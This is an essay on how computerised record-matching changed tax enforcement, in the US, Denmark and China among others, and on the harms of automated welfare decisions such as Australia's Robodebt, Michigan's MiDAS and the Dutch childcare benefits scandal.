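The IRS keeps Americans' addresses and incomes to check their tax returns. Some of the best evidence that computers made governments stronger comes from this kind of checking, which reduces what taxpayers can expect to gain from cheating.

The nurse who earns wages and lets out a flat pays tax at 20 per cent, so leaving £1,000 off her return would save her £200. If the tax office finds out, she must pay the £200 and a penalty of, say, £100. Cheating makes financial sense if the tax saved is greater than the chance of detection multiplied by the tax and penalty together.

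| What she hides | Tax saved | Chance of detection | Tax and penalty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 of rent, which only she reports | £200 | 2% | £300 | £6 |
| £1,000 of wages, which her employer also reports | £200 | 95% | £300 | £285 |

With this penalty, hiding money pays only if the chance of detection is below two-thirds (£200 divided by £300). If the penalty is a fraction *f* of the unpaid tax, the break-even chance is 1 ÷ (1 + *f*), whatever the tax rate. Audits alone are far too rare to reach that chance. Around 1990 the IRS audited only about 1 per cent of individual returns, according to GAO's *Erroneous Dependent and Filing Status Claims* (1993). At that rate, the penalty would have to be 99 times the unpaid tax to deter somebody who thought only about money. Third-party reporting makes detection nearly certain for the income it covers, if somebody compares the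 two reports.

It also requires employers to report honestly. A private firm usually has a reason to do so, because it can deduct wages from its taxable profit. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez give another reason in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016). A firm and its staff could agree to report low wages and share the tax they saved, but in a firm with hundreds of employees, any one of them could expose the arrangement after a quarrel. The risk is much lower in a small business, such as a café whose owner pays a cousin in cash.

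### Auditing forty thousand Danes

Most people in rich countries seem to pay most of their tax, even though this arithmetic implies they would hide nearly all the income that only they report. Either they are honest or they have little opportunity to cheat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested these explanations with an experiment in Denmark.

Researchers drew a random sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. Auditors thoroughly checked the returns of a randomly chosen half, without warning, and did not audit the other half. The following year, the researchers told some people from each half that their next return had a 50 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of being audited.

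The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of the working paper, gives evasion rates of 0.2 to 0.9 per cent for such income and about 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported. This self-reported income made up about 5 per cent of all income but accounted for 87 per cent of detected evasion. Overall, people hid about 2 per cent of their income.

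The researchers assigned audits and warnings at random, but not third-party reporting, so the gap between 37 per cent and less than 1 per cent could partly reflect the kind of people who have self-reported income, such as the self-employed. However, the randomised results support the calculating explanation. Past audits and warnings of future ones both led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no such effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little left to hide. Auditors also miss cash that leaves no trace, so the true rate for self-reported income was probably higher than 37 per cent.

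### Four hundred miles of tape

American employers had reported wages to the Treasury since 1937, but the IRS had never checked all of their reports against tax returns. Two laws helped make it possible to do so by computer. In October 1961 Congress authorised the IRS to require identity numbers on returns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Religious Objections to Use of Social Security Numbers on Tax Returns*. The Revenue Act of 1962 required payers of wages, interest, dividends and some other kinds of income to tell the IRS how much they had paid and to whom. The forms for these reports are called information returns.

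The identity numbers would link each report to the right person. Time's *The U.S. Taxpayer*, written in the early 1960s while the IRS was still building the system, explained that 85 per cent of taxpayers would use their Social Security numbers and the rest would receive new ones. Banks and companies would have to put the same numbers on their reports.

The IRS kept everyone's account in a single master file at Martinsburg, West Virginia. If a bank reported on paper that it had paid somebody $400 in interest, staff at a regional centre transcribed the report onto magnetic tape and sent the tape to Martinsburg. Computers there matched the report with the tax return that had the same taxpayer number. The results went back to the regional centre, whose staff wrote to the taxpayer if the report and the return disagreed. Time magazine expected the complete file to cover 80 million people and companies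 on 400 miles of tape, in one room of about 30 by 40 feet. The computers would cost $7 million a year to rent.

The IRS began processing returns by computer in 1962, starting with business returns in seven south-eastern states, and reached the whole country in January 1967. The commissioner, Mortimer Caplin, used the computers as a threat before they were in place. "This is a very good time to clean the slate," he told taxpayers, and suggested that anyone with doubts about past returns visit the local tax office. His warning could work as long as people believed it, whatever the computers could do.

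Nobody seems to have measured how many people took his advice. In *Automation and Tax Administration*, Caplin's successor, Sheldon Cohen, attributed only $6 million in revenue directly to the computers since January 1962, less than the annual rent that Time had reported. IRS collections rose from $91.7 billion in 1960 to $128.8 billion in 1966, but Cohen warned that this didn't prove the IRS had become more effective, because the economy had grown so much.

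The clearest early gains came from simpler checks that needed no information from third parties. Before sending a refund, for example, the computer looked up whether the taxpayer owed money from an earlier year. It also checked the arithmetic on about 110 million returns. William Smith, who was deputy commissioner when he wrote *Automation in Tax Administration* around 1970, reported that correcting arithmetic had added $315 million to collections in one year and returned $140 million to taxpayers who had overpaid. He thought these corrections alone nearly repaid the cost of the whole system.

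Matching was harder because most information returns still arrived on paper. In 1965, ten organisations sent theirs on magnetic tape instead, a total of 1.65 million items. By about 1970, more than 48 million of some 350 million items came on tape. Each one saved the IRS about 12.5 cents in typing and handling. At that rate, transferring the remaining 300 million from paper to tape would have cost the IRS nearly $38 million a year, more than five times the rent that Time had reported for the computers.

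### 108 million unused forms

In October 1980, two years after the government had dropped the more ambitious Tax Administration System, the auditors reported on how far matching had come. GAO's *IRS Can Expand And Improve Computer Processing Of Information Returns* (1980) found that employers, banks and others had filed 525 million information returns for 1978. The IRS used about 79 per cent of them in its matching programme, and left at least 108 million unused. These were the largest groups, by the auditors' estimates, which add up to slightly more than 108 million:

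| Unused information returns for 1978 | Number | Why the IRS did not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Paper forms about interest, dividends and other income except wages | 57 million | Too costly to type |
| Forms about payments to businesses | 34 million | The IRS matched only individuals' returns |
| Wage forms sent to the Social Security Administration | 24 million | Arrived too late |

The IRS typed only a sample of the paper forms, chosen by the first letter of the recipient's surname. Suppose a small bank reported on paper that it had paid $2,000 in interest to a customer whose surname began with a letter outside the sample. If she left the interest off her tax return, the IRS had proof of the omission but would not find it by matching.

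The auditors concluded that the computers had enough capacity to match all the forms. Including the remaining ones would have increased the matching workload by about 26 per cent, and matching took up only about 7 per cent of the work at Martinsburg. The typing terminals also had spare capacity. At the Andover centre in Massachusetts, typing the 4.7 million paper forms it had left out would have taken 121,000 hours. Its terminals could run for 1.6 million hours between January and June, but the centre planned to staff them for only 490,000. Officials there agreed that the equipment was sufficient but worried about hiring and keeping staff.

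The IRS was also short of staff to follow up the discrepancies that more matching would reveal. This was the only stage where computers might also have become a bottleneck, because the machines that handled case files were at or near capacity in some centres. Even without extra forms, the IRS needed about three years to process one year's information returns, so someone who hid income in 1977 might not hear about it until 1979 or later.

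More typing would probably have paid for itself. The IRS estimated that using a 15 per cent sample of the paper forms for 1980 would cost $85 million and bring in $483 million after refunds, while typing all of them would cost $125 million and bring in $590 million. Each additional dollar would therefore have returned about $2.70, compared with an average of $5.70 for the sample. The auditors did not check these estimates. The IRS asked for money to type a third of the paper forms in 1981, but the request exceeded the Treasury's budget ceiling.

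The share of information returns that the IRS used rose from 54 to 79 per cent in a single year, mainly because from tax year 1978 the Social Security Administration received employers' wage forms and tried to pass all of them on to the IRS. The IRS had previously typed only a fraction of the paper forms. But the Social Security Administration could not read about half of its magnetic files at the first attempt, and its scanners rejected 42 per cent of the paper forms, often because employers had used the wrong ink or typeface. An IRS trial with scanners in 1978 also went badly because the forms were not designed for machines to read.

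A discrepancy between two records does not prove that anyone cheated. GAO later examined 61,000 cases from tax year 1987 that IRS staff had pursued without result. Faulty matching explained 53 per cent of them. For example, some taxpayers had declared the income on a line of the return that the computer did not check, and some payers had reported the same payment twice.

### Seven million missing dependants

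American taxpayers could reduce their taxable income by a fixed amount for each dependant, usually a child. Until 1987 they only had to write the dependant's name, so a parent could invent a child without much fear of getting caught. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 required a Social Security number for every dependant aged five or over, beginning with returns for 1987.

Taxpayers claimed 77 million dependants for 1986 but 70 million for 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The IRS’ Case of Missing Children*. An IRS study estimated the extra tax for 1987 at $2.8 billion, or about $400 for each missing dependant. The study also found 11,627 taxpayers who each listed at least seven fewer children than the year before, according to Deseret News' *Where Have All the Dependents Gone?* (1990). By the time of that article, the IRS had closed 90 per cent of those cases, with an average tax increase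 of $2,200.

Some of the missing dependants were real children whose divorced parents had both claimed them, so Deseret News went too far in concluding that the missing dependants had never existed. The IRS estimated that about 1.5 million duplicate claims remained on returns for 1988. John Szilagyi, the IRS researcher who designed the rule, thought that 80 per cent of the missing children had probably never existed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *IRS Says US Taxpayers Invent Kids as Tax Dodge*. He was judging his own idea, but it is hard to think of another reason why millions of children would disappear from tax returns in one year. In 1989, a similar rule required parents claiming a tax credit for childcare to identify the person they paid. The number of claims fell by 30 per cent, and 2.6 million fewer babysitters were listed on tax returns.

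For 1988, the IRS checked only about 3 per cent of the new numbers against other returns and government records, and it did not check all of them until the 1995 filing season, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (1993). So most of the fall in claims came from the requirement itself. A taxpayer who had invented a child now had to invent a number too, or borrow someone else's, and could not know that the IRS was unlikely to check it.

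People kept making false claims that could not be detected from a dependant's number. The auditors estimated that taxpayers wrongly claimed 9 million dependants for 1988, after the rule had taken effect. In a sample representing 6.1 million of these claims, nearly three-quarters failed because the taxpayer had not provided more than half of the dependant's support or had no records to prove it. Full matching could have found 39 per cent of the errors, such as two people claiming the same child, and brought in $751 million at a cost of about $52 million. To find the other 61 per cent, the IRS had to interview taxpayers or look through their papers.

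### A mill, a weaver and a shirtmaker

Value-added tax (VAT) lets a tax office check a firm's claims against the records of other firms. Each firm charges the tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it has paid on its purchases, and sends the difference to the government. Here is an invented example with a tax of 10 per cent, in which a mill with no purchases of its own sells yarn to a weaver, who sells cloth to a shirtmaker, who sells shirts to the public:

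| Firm | Sales before tax | Tax on sales | Deduction for tax on purchases | Payment to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Weaver | 250 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Shirtmaker | 400 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| **Total** | | | | **40** |

The government receives 40, which is 10 per cent of what the public paid for the shirts. If the weaver alters the mill's invoice so that the yarn appears to have cost 200, he deducts 20 instead of 10 and pays 5 instead of 15. His own papers look consistent, but the mill has declared a sale of 100 with tax of 10. Anyone who compares the two records can see that one is false.

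The mill might instead understate the sale, declaring only 50. It would save 5 in tax, but the weaver would lose 5 in deductions and would want a correct invoice. Because the mill's gain equals the weaver's loss, the two would be no better off overall by agreeing on a false figure. This protection does not extend to the shirtmaker's sales, because its customers cannot deduct the tax and may not care whether they get a receipt.

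But comparing the records is hard in a country with millions of firms, because the mill's copy of the invoice could be in a tax office a thousand miles from the weaver's.

### China's 84-digit codes

China introduced VAT nationwide in 1994 with handwritten invoices. Firms took their records to the local tax office every month, and officials who doubted an invoice had to look for the other firm's copy by hand. A firm could easily add or change a figure (Fan, Liu and colleagues, *Technological Adoption and Taxation*, 2024).

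Within months, the government began a computer trial in 50 cities, called the Golden Tax Project. Typists entered invoices into a central database, where officials could look them up by number. The trial failed because typists made mistakes and firms could still use false invoices from outside the 50 cities. The government ended it after processing 380 million invoices.

The second phase, which started in 2001, removed both weaknesses. When one firm sold something to another, a computer produced the invoice, printed an 84-digit encrypted code on it, and sent the details to a national database. The tax office required these invoices for transactions above 100,000 yuan in 2001, above 10,000 yuan in 2002, and for all transactions from January 2003. A firm could no longer invent an invoice, because officials would not find its code in the database.

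This design largely avoided the American bottleneck because both firms' records came from the same electronic original, so nobody had to type the invoices. The number of tax officials per province stayed about the same during these years. The tax authority counted 11,952 suspected fraudulent invoices in January 2001 and 1,475 in December, and called the project a "silver bullet" against evasion. But it was evaluating its own project, and its count could not include false invoices that nobody had suspected.

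VAT payments by large manufacturers rose quickly after 2001, but so did the whole economy. Every firm had to join the system at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Fan and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, as Garfias and Sellars did with Mexican districts, but compared industries that had different reasons to cheat. Firms could deduct tax on materials but not on wages, rent or interest. Sugar refiners spent most of their money on materials and had little need for false deductions, while cigarette makers had few genuine deductions and more to gain from inventing some. If the computers stopped false deductions, cigarette makers' payments should have risen more than sugar refiners'.

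Fan and colleagues measured each industry's exposure using national statistics from 1997, which a separate office had compiled and the tax authority could not use against firms. Costs that firms could not deduct averaged 39.7 per cent of sales, ranging from 24 per cent in the least exposed industry to 60 per cent in the most exposed. After the reform, tax payments rose more in the exposed industries. Reported sales did not, and if anything fell slightly, while deductions fell sharply. This is what one would expect if firms had been exaggerating their purchases, whereas faster growth in the exposed industries would have raised their sales as well.

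The headline estimate comes from a short calculation:

1. The estimated effect of the reform was 1.634 million yuan per firm for an industry with no deductible costs, compared with an industry where every cost was deductible.
2. The average industry was 15.3 percentage points more exposed than the least exposed one, so the effect on an average firm was about 250,000 yuan.
3. The average firm's annual VAT bill grew by 1.826 million yuan between 1998 and 2007, so the reform accounted for 13.7 per cent of the growth.

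The calculation assumes that the reform had no effect on the least exposed industry, which probably makes the result too low. But the design also assumes that the industries' payments would have followed the same path without the reform. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and freer trade may have affected cigarettes and sugar differently. The study's second headline figure, that the gain equalled 11.7 per cent of China's VAT revenue in 2000, is weaker. The firms in the sample account for only about 4 per cent, and the rest rests on the assumption that other manufacturers responded in the same way.

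The estimate also changed a good deal between drafts. In 2018, one draft of *The Dynamic Effects of Computerized VAT Invoices on Chinese Manufacturing Firms* credited the reform with 14.4 per cent of cumulative VAT revenue, and another version with 10.8 per cent. *The Effects of Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) put it at 23.5 per cent over five years, and a revision called *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* at 27.1 per cent. These are shares of all VAT revenue, so they are not directly comparable with the published 13.7 per cent, which is a share of revenue growth.

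The account of which industries were most exposed to the reform also seems to have changed. In a 2018 summary on VoxChina, Fan and colleagues wrote that auditors had concentrated on industries with few deductible inputs, so the reform made the most difference to those with many. The published paper reports the opposite, though the summary may just be badly worded. The finding that false deductions fell is still more reliable than any particular percentage.

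In several drafts, the gain also shrank with time. In the 2018 summary, the exposed firms' additional payments grew until 2004, then declined but remained positive. Firms that could no longer cheat faced a higher effective tax rate, and over several years they bought less, produced less and so owed less. Fan and colleagues think it unlikely that firms had instead learned to cheat again, for instance by buying genuine invoices on the black market for goods they had never received, because deductions kept falling and new false invoices would have raised them. Their 2023 draft, *The Dynamic Effects of Computerizing VAT Invoices in China*, also found smaller gains in the long run and attributed at least part of the decline to a fall in real output.

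### Costs that nobody else reports

Matching can also shift evasion to another line of the tax return. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador that had declared lower sales than other sources showed. When the tax authority told them about the difference, many firms corrected their sales figures. But for every additional dollar of sales, they declared 96 cents more in costs.

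Suppose a firm has reported sales of $100,000 and costs of $90,000, but the tax authority knows that its sales were $130,000. If the firm corrects only its sales, its profit rises from $10,000 to $40,000, and at a tax rate of 25 per cent it owes another $7,500. If it also raises its reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of sales, its profit rises to only $11,200 and it owes another $300. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since a firm that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them. But the authority could not check most of them, so it gained little from knowing the sales.

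Ecuador's tax authority had information on one side of firms' accounts, while China's invoices covered both sides of each sale between firms. This may explain much of the difference in results. Even the Chinese system left out the final sale to the public, which other governments have tried to record with machines in shops. Fan and colleagues cite studies that found VAT payments rose by about 8 per cent with electronic billing machines in Rwanda and by about 22 per cent with electronic sales registers in Ethiopia. Uganda has introduced electronic invoices, and Lees, Jouste and colleagues study their effect on VAT compliance in *The Panopticon Taxman* (2025).

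Replacing paper with computers does not by itself raise revenue. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022) studied firms in Tajikistan that began to file their tax returns electronically instead of handing them to an official. The average payment hardly changed. Firms that had probably been evading tax paid more and others paid less, which suggests that officials had been letting some firms off and overcharging others. Electronic filing gave the government no new information about the firms' sales, but it removed meetings where officials could make private deals.

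In much of the world, local tax offices have the more basic problem of finding taxpayers' houses. *Technology and Local State Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with property tax collectors in a Ghanaian municipality. Some collectors, chosen at random, received a tablet that showed them where the properties on their list were. They delivered 27 per cent more bills than the others and collected 103 per cent more money, or about 60 per cent more per bill. Reaching more houses therefore explains only part of the gain. Collectors with tablets also learned faster which households were able and willing to pay, and spent more of their time on them.

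## Who decides once the rules are written into software?

The Ghanaian tax collectors used what they learned from their tablets to choose which households to visit. They were exercising discretion, an official's freedom to decide a case on its facts where the rules leave room. Computers can give officials more information for such choices, as the tablets did, or take the choices away from them.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described how much depends on such choices. Police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face have more cases than they can handle properly, so they develop short cuts. Courts process young offenders in bulk while holding on to the ideal of a full hearing for each one. Police recruits learn that they can stop young people in some neighbourhoods merely for their age, race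 and location, because judges will back them up. Lipsky argued that such routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out", whatever the legislature intended.

Railways made it easier for superiors to watch officials like these. Software can go further and make the decision in their place.

### The student who came by car

Dutch education officials once decided who should get a student grant and how much. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how they did it. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. One girl received less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

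The ministry introduced computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store students' details and print letters. But a computer could print decisions only if officials had sorted them into standard types, and sorting them required the same facts about every student. So automating the printing forced the office to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal. From 1986, under a new and very detailed law, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. An official looked at a case only if the student objected.

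Traffic fines changed all at once in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could hear the driver's reasons. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. Drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to get a reduction, but the new law did not allow one.

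Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the system. Laws contain vague terms, which the designers have to turn into exact instructions for a computer. The designers of the student grant system, for example, had to decide how it would calculate travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's mistake affects every student in the same position, whereas the official who disapproved of cars could harm only the students he saw. The students and parliament may not even know that the designer made a choice.

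The argument rests on two Dutch agencies that handled large numbers of similar cases under "if this, then that" rules. Bovens and Zouridis do not extend it to teaching, nursing or most police work. For agencies like the two they studied, they recommend publishing the decision rules and adding hardship clauses, which let an official depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust.

### Half a year's wages over 26 fortnights

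Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm one design choice can do. Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on their income in each fortnight, so that someone without work gets help at the time. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, compared the income recipients had declared with the wages employers had reported to the tax office. According to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), this produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates and amounts.

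From July 2015 the government replaced most of this checking with a simple calculation called income averaging. Consider an invented woman who worked full-time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and then became a student. Suppose that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. (The real income tests were more complicated.)

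| Per fortnight | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Her actual wage | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Wage assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on the assumed wage | none claimed | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | $450 |

Her employer correctly reported $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, she seemed to have been overpaid by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, or $5,850 in total. A 10 per cent penalty brought the bill to $6,435, although she had been entitled to all of the $6,500 she received.

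Deanna Amato was in roughly this position. She worked full-time for six months before returning to study, and her 2019 court case forced the government to admit that averaging was unlawful. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford used government data to calculate what share of recipients with earnings had a stable income through the year. It was below 3 per cent among those on youth payments, about 5 per cent among the unemployed and adult students, and at most 10 per cent among parents.

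Averaging could also favour the recipient. Under the invented rules, someone on benefit all year who earned $200 every other fortnight should lose $50 of benefit in each fortnight she had earnings. If her earnings were averaged to $100 a fortnight, she would lose nothing. But for people who had moved between full-time work and benefits, the error was large and always went against them.

The system averaged people's annual earnings across the year when they did not reply or could not prove what they had earned each fortnight. It did the same to people who followed the letter's instructions and confirmed online that their employer's annual total was correct, and they received no warning of this. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, according to the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme.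 *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview at length.

The scheme removed a processing bottleneck because staff no longer asked employers for details. Recipients instead had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months. The first letters left out the compliance team's telephone number, and staff had instructions to send callers back to the website. From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as staff had previously reviewed in a year.

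### Twenty-nine rulings and no change

The government had reason to doubt the scheme's legality from the start. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed.

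By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). The department corrected those debts, did not appeal, and kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them.

The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, investigated complaints in 2017 and accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had, though only the computer's arithmetic was correct. The government cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound, and did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019. The Royal Commission later found that deception involving the Department of Social Services had shaped the report.

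By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the debts. In 2021 Judge Bernard Murphy approved a first settlement of the class action, which added $112 million. Murphy saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

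The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The claimants returned to court and alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had known they were acting unlawfully or had not cared whether they were. In June 2026 another judge approved a new settlement, under which the government will pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The case settled before trial, so no court has ruled on the misfeasance claim. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, considered the claim stronger for the period after the start of 2017, when the scheme's problems were widely known.

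People who had repaid money can claim $1,750 without further proof, or more if they can show greater losses. For the first time, close relatives can claim for psychiatric illness if a Robodebt contributed to someone's death. The last payments should arrive by July 2028, almost nine years after averaging ended. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and the two settlements add up to about $2.4 billion, so most of that cost appears to be money the government was never owed.

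### Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits

The American state of Michigan made a similar mistake in its unemployment insurance. In October 2013 it introduced a computer system, MiDAS, which looked for claimants who had been paid too much and decided whether they had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes averaged a person's wages, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had found work. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system recorded fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

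Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Of another 22,589 that involved staff, 44 per cent were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the figures do not show how many errors staff prevented, but staff clearly missed a great many. Bovens and Zouridis mention an earlier Dutch study which found that most errors occurred when software gave officials incomplete support, because the officials relied on it too much. The Michigan agency refunded money it had wrongly collected, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had seized.

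The Dutch childcare benefit scandal began with a harsh rule. The state paid part of the cost of childcare and parents paid the rest. Suppose a year's care cost €10,000, the benefit covered 80 per cent, and the parents could prove they had paid only €1,500 of their €2,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, €9,500 of costs would count, the benefit would be €7,600, and the family would repay €400. The tax office, which paid the benefit, demanded the whole €8,000 back.

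From 2013 the tax office also used a self-learning program to choose which applications its staff should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the program treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Staff received the highest-scoring applications without an explanation of the scores, so they could not tell that nationality had contributed. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and treated many as fraudsters over missing signatures or small mistakes.

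The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents. This number is a poor measure of the program's accuracy, because many of these parents suffered from the repayment rule or the group investigations.

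### Would a clerk have made the same mistake?

Some of Robodebt's faults were ordinary software defects. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same job twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Even if programmers had fixed these defects, the system would still have produced false debts by averaging income.

For about a year before the online system opened, staff applied the new averaging approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. The error was in the policy, which contradicted a law that already required officials to use actual fortnightly income. The computer let the government repeat the error 20,000 times a week, with few staff in a position to notice it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission also found the system extremely rigid, because the rules stayed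 in force until somebody changed the code.

In Michigan the main fault was designing the system to infer fraud, which means deliberate deception, from a missed deadline. A clerk with the same instructions would have reached the same result, but one who telephoned claimants would have discovered that many had never seen the questionnaire.

The Dutch repayment rule would have ruined families even if the software had worked perfectly, because officials and judges believed the law required it. The law on benefits had no general hardship clause until parliament added one in 2020, eighteen years after Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses. The program's use of nationality to select people for checks was a separate fault, for which the officials who approved it were responsible.

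Better programming would therefore have prevented only part of the harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of them about legal advice, Cabinet papers and the duties of public servants. On automation, it asked the government to publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, to consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions, and to offer people a clear way to challenge those decisions. It also called for proper consultation with frontline staff. The legal scholar Terry Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms of this kind protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

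### Fewer hands in the payment

The old discretion was open to abuse. Computers made it harder for Dutch officials to cut a student's grant out of dislike for the student's car or a belief that girls should sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research finding that decisions followed the law much more closely when software supported the whole process. Electronic tax filing in Tajikistan also left less room for private deals.

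The best measured case comes from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which paid poor villagers for work on public projects. The money passed through local officials and post offices, and some of it never reached the villagers. Officials could, for instance, report more days than a villager had worked and keep the difference. The state began issuing Smartcards, which linked a bank account to the holder's fingerprints, and had banks pay people in their own villages through local agents.

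*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) evaluated the change. The government introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. About two years later, the share of the programme's money that went missing was 41 per cent lower in subdistricts that had the cards than in those still waiting for them. Workers also waited less for their wages and overwhelmingly preferred the new system. These gains came even though many payments still went through the old channels.

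The cards came with a new payment channel, so the study does not measure the effect of fingerprint checks alone. The same researchers tested such checks more directly in the state of Jharkhand, where shops sold subsidised food to 15 million people. Requiring a fingerprint did not reduce theft by itself. People who had not yet registered an identity number received 10 per cent less food. Dishonest shopkeepers had mostly been giving real customers less than their due, which a fingerprint could not detect. Software reduces corruption if it controls the step at which officials take the money. Otherwise it can add an obstacle for honest people without reducing theft.

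### The cities that bought computers

Someone must also choose which step to automate, and for whose benefit. *Computers and Politics* (1982), by Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer, examined these questions in 42 American city governments in the 1970s. It found that computing mostly strengthened those who already had power, rather than transferring power to technical experts, helping managers to run cities more rationally, or spreading influence among many groups. Leaders with money and authority decided what to computerise, so the systems tended to produce the information they wanted. The mayor or the professional city manager usually gained, depending on which of them dominated the city.

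The study covers one country in the age of large central computers, and it relies heavily on what officials told the researchers about who had influence. It cannot rule out that the same people would have gained power anyway. But its findings fit Robodebt well. Ministers and senior officials chose the calculation, frontline staff lost much of their ability to correct it, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing.

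It also fits Andhra Pradesh, where the state government used the Smartcards against its own local intermediaries, much as the Spanish Crown had used mercury. But there the poor benefited, because the government wanted the wages to reach them. The Australian government wanted bigger savings. Before anyone had tested the online system, it had promised that the package that included Robodebt would save $1.7 billion over five years.

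## Why did many government computer projects change little?

Robodebt could do so much harm because its software was in regular use. Many government computer projects never reached that stage. Researchers rarely study the effects of these projects because there is little to measure, so a list of successes such as China's VAT invoices makes new technology look more reliable than it is.

### One file, five attempts

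The IRS has been trying to replace its master files of taxpayers' accounts since 1968. GAO (1990) traces the early attempts listed in this table, and GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) covers the latest.

| Years | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1978 | Redesign of the whole system | Dropped before anyone built it |
| 1982–1986 | Three different approaches | None got beyond planning |
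| 1986–1995 | Tax Systems Modernization | Congress stopped it after the IRS had spent at least $2 billion |
| About 2000–2009 | Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) | Abandoned |
| From 2009 | CADE 2 and related projects | $2 billion spent by September 2024, with completion planned for 2028 |

The IRS's Tax Systems Modernization programme was the costliest failure. By early 1990 the IRS had spent $120 million on it and expected to spend several billion, but had not finished the plan that would define the programme. The budget included 5 projects in 1989, 17 in 1990 and 8 in 1991. According to GAO, the IRS had spent $2.5 billion by 1995 and expected the total to pass $8 billion by 2001. Congress halted the programme in 1995, and Government Executive's *Road to Perdition* (2004) describes the results as "next to nothing".

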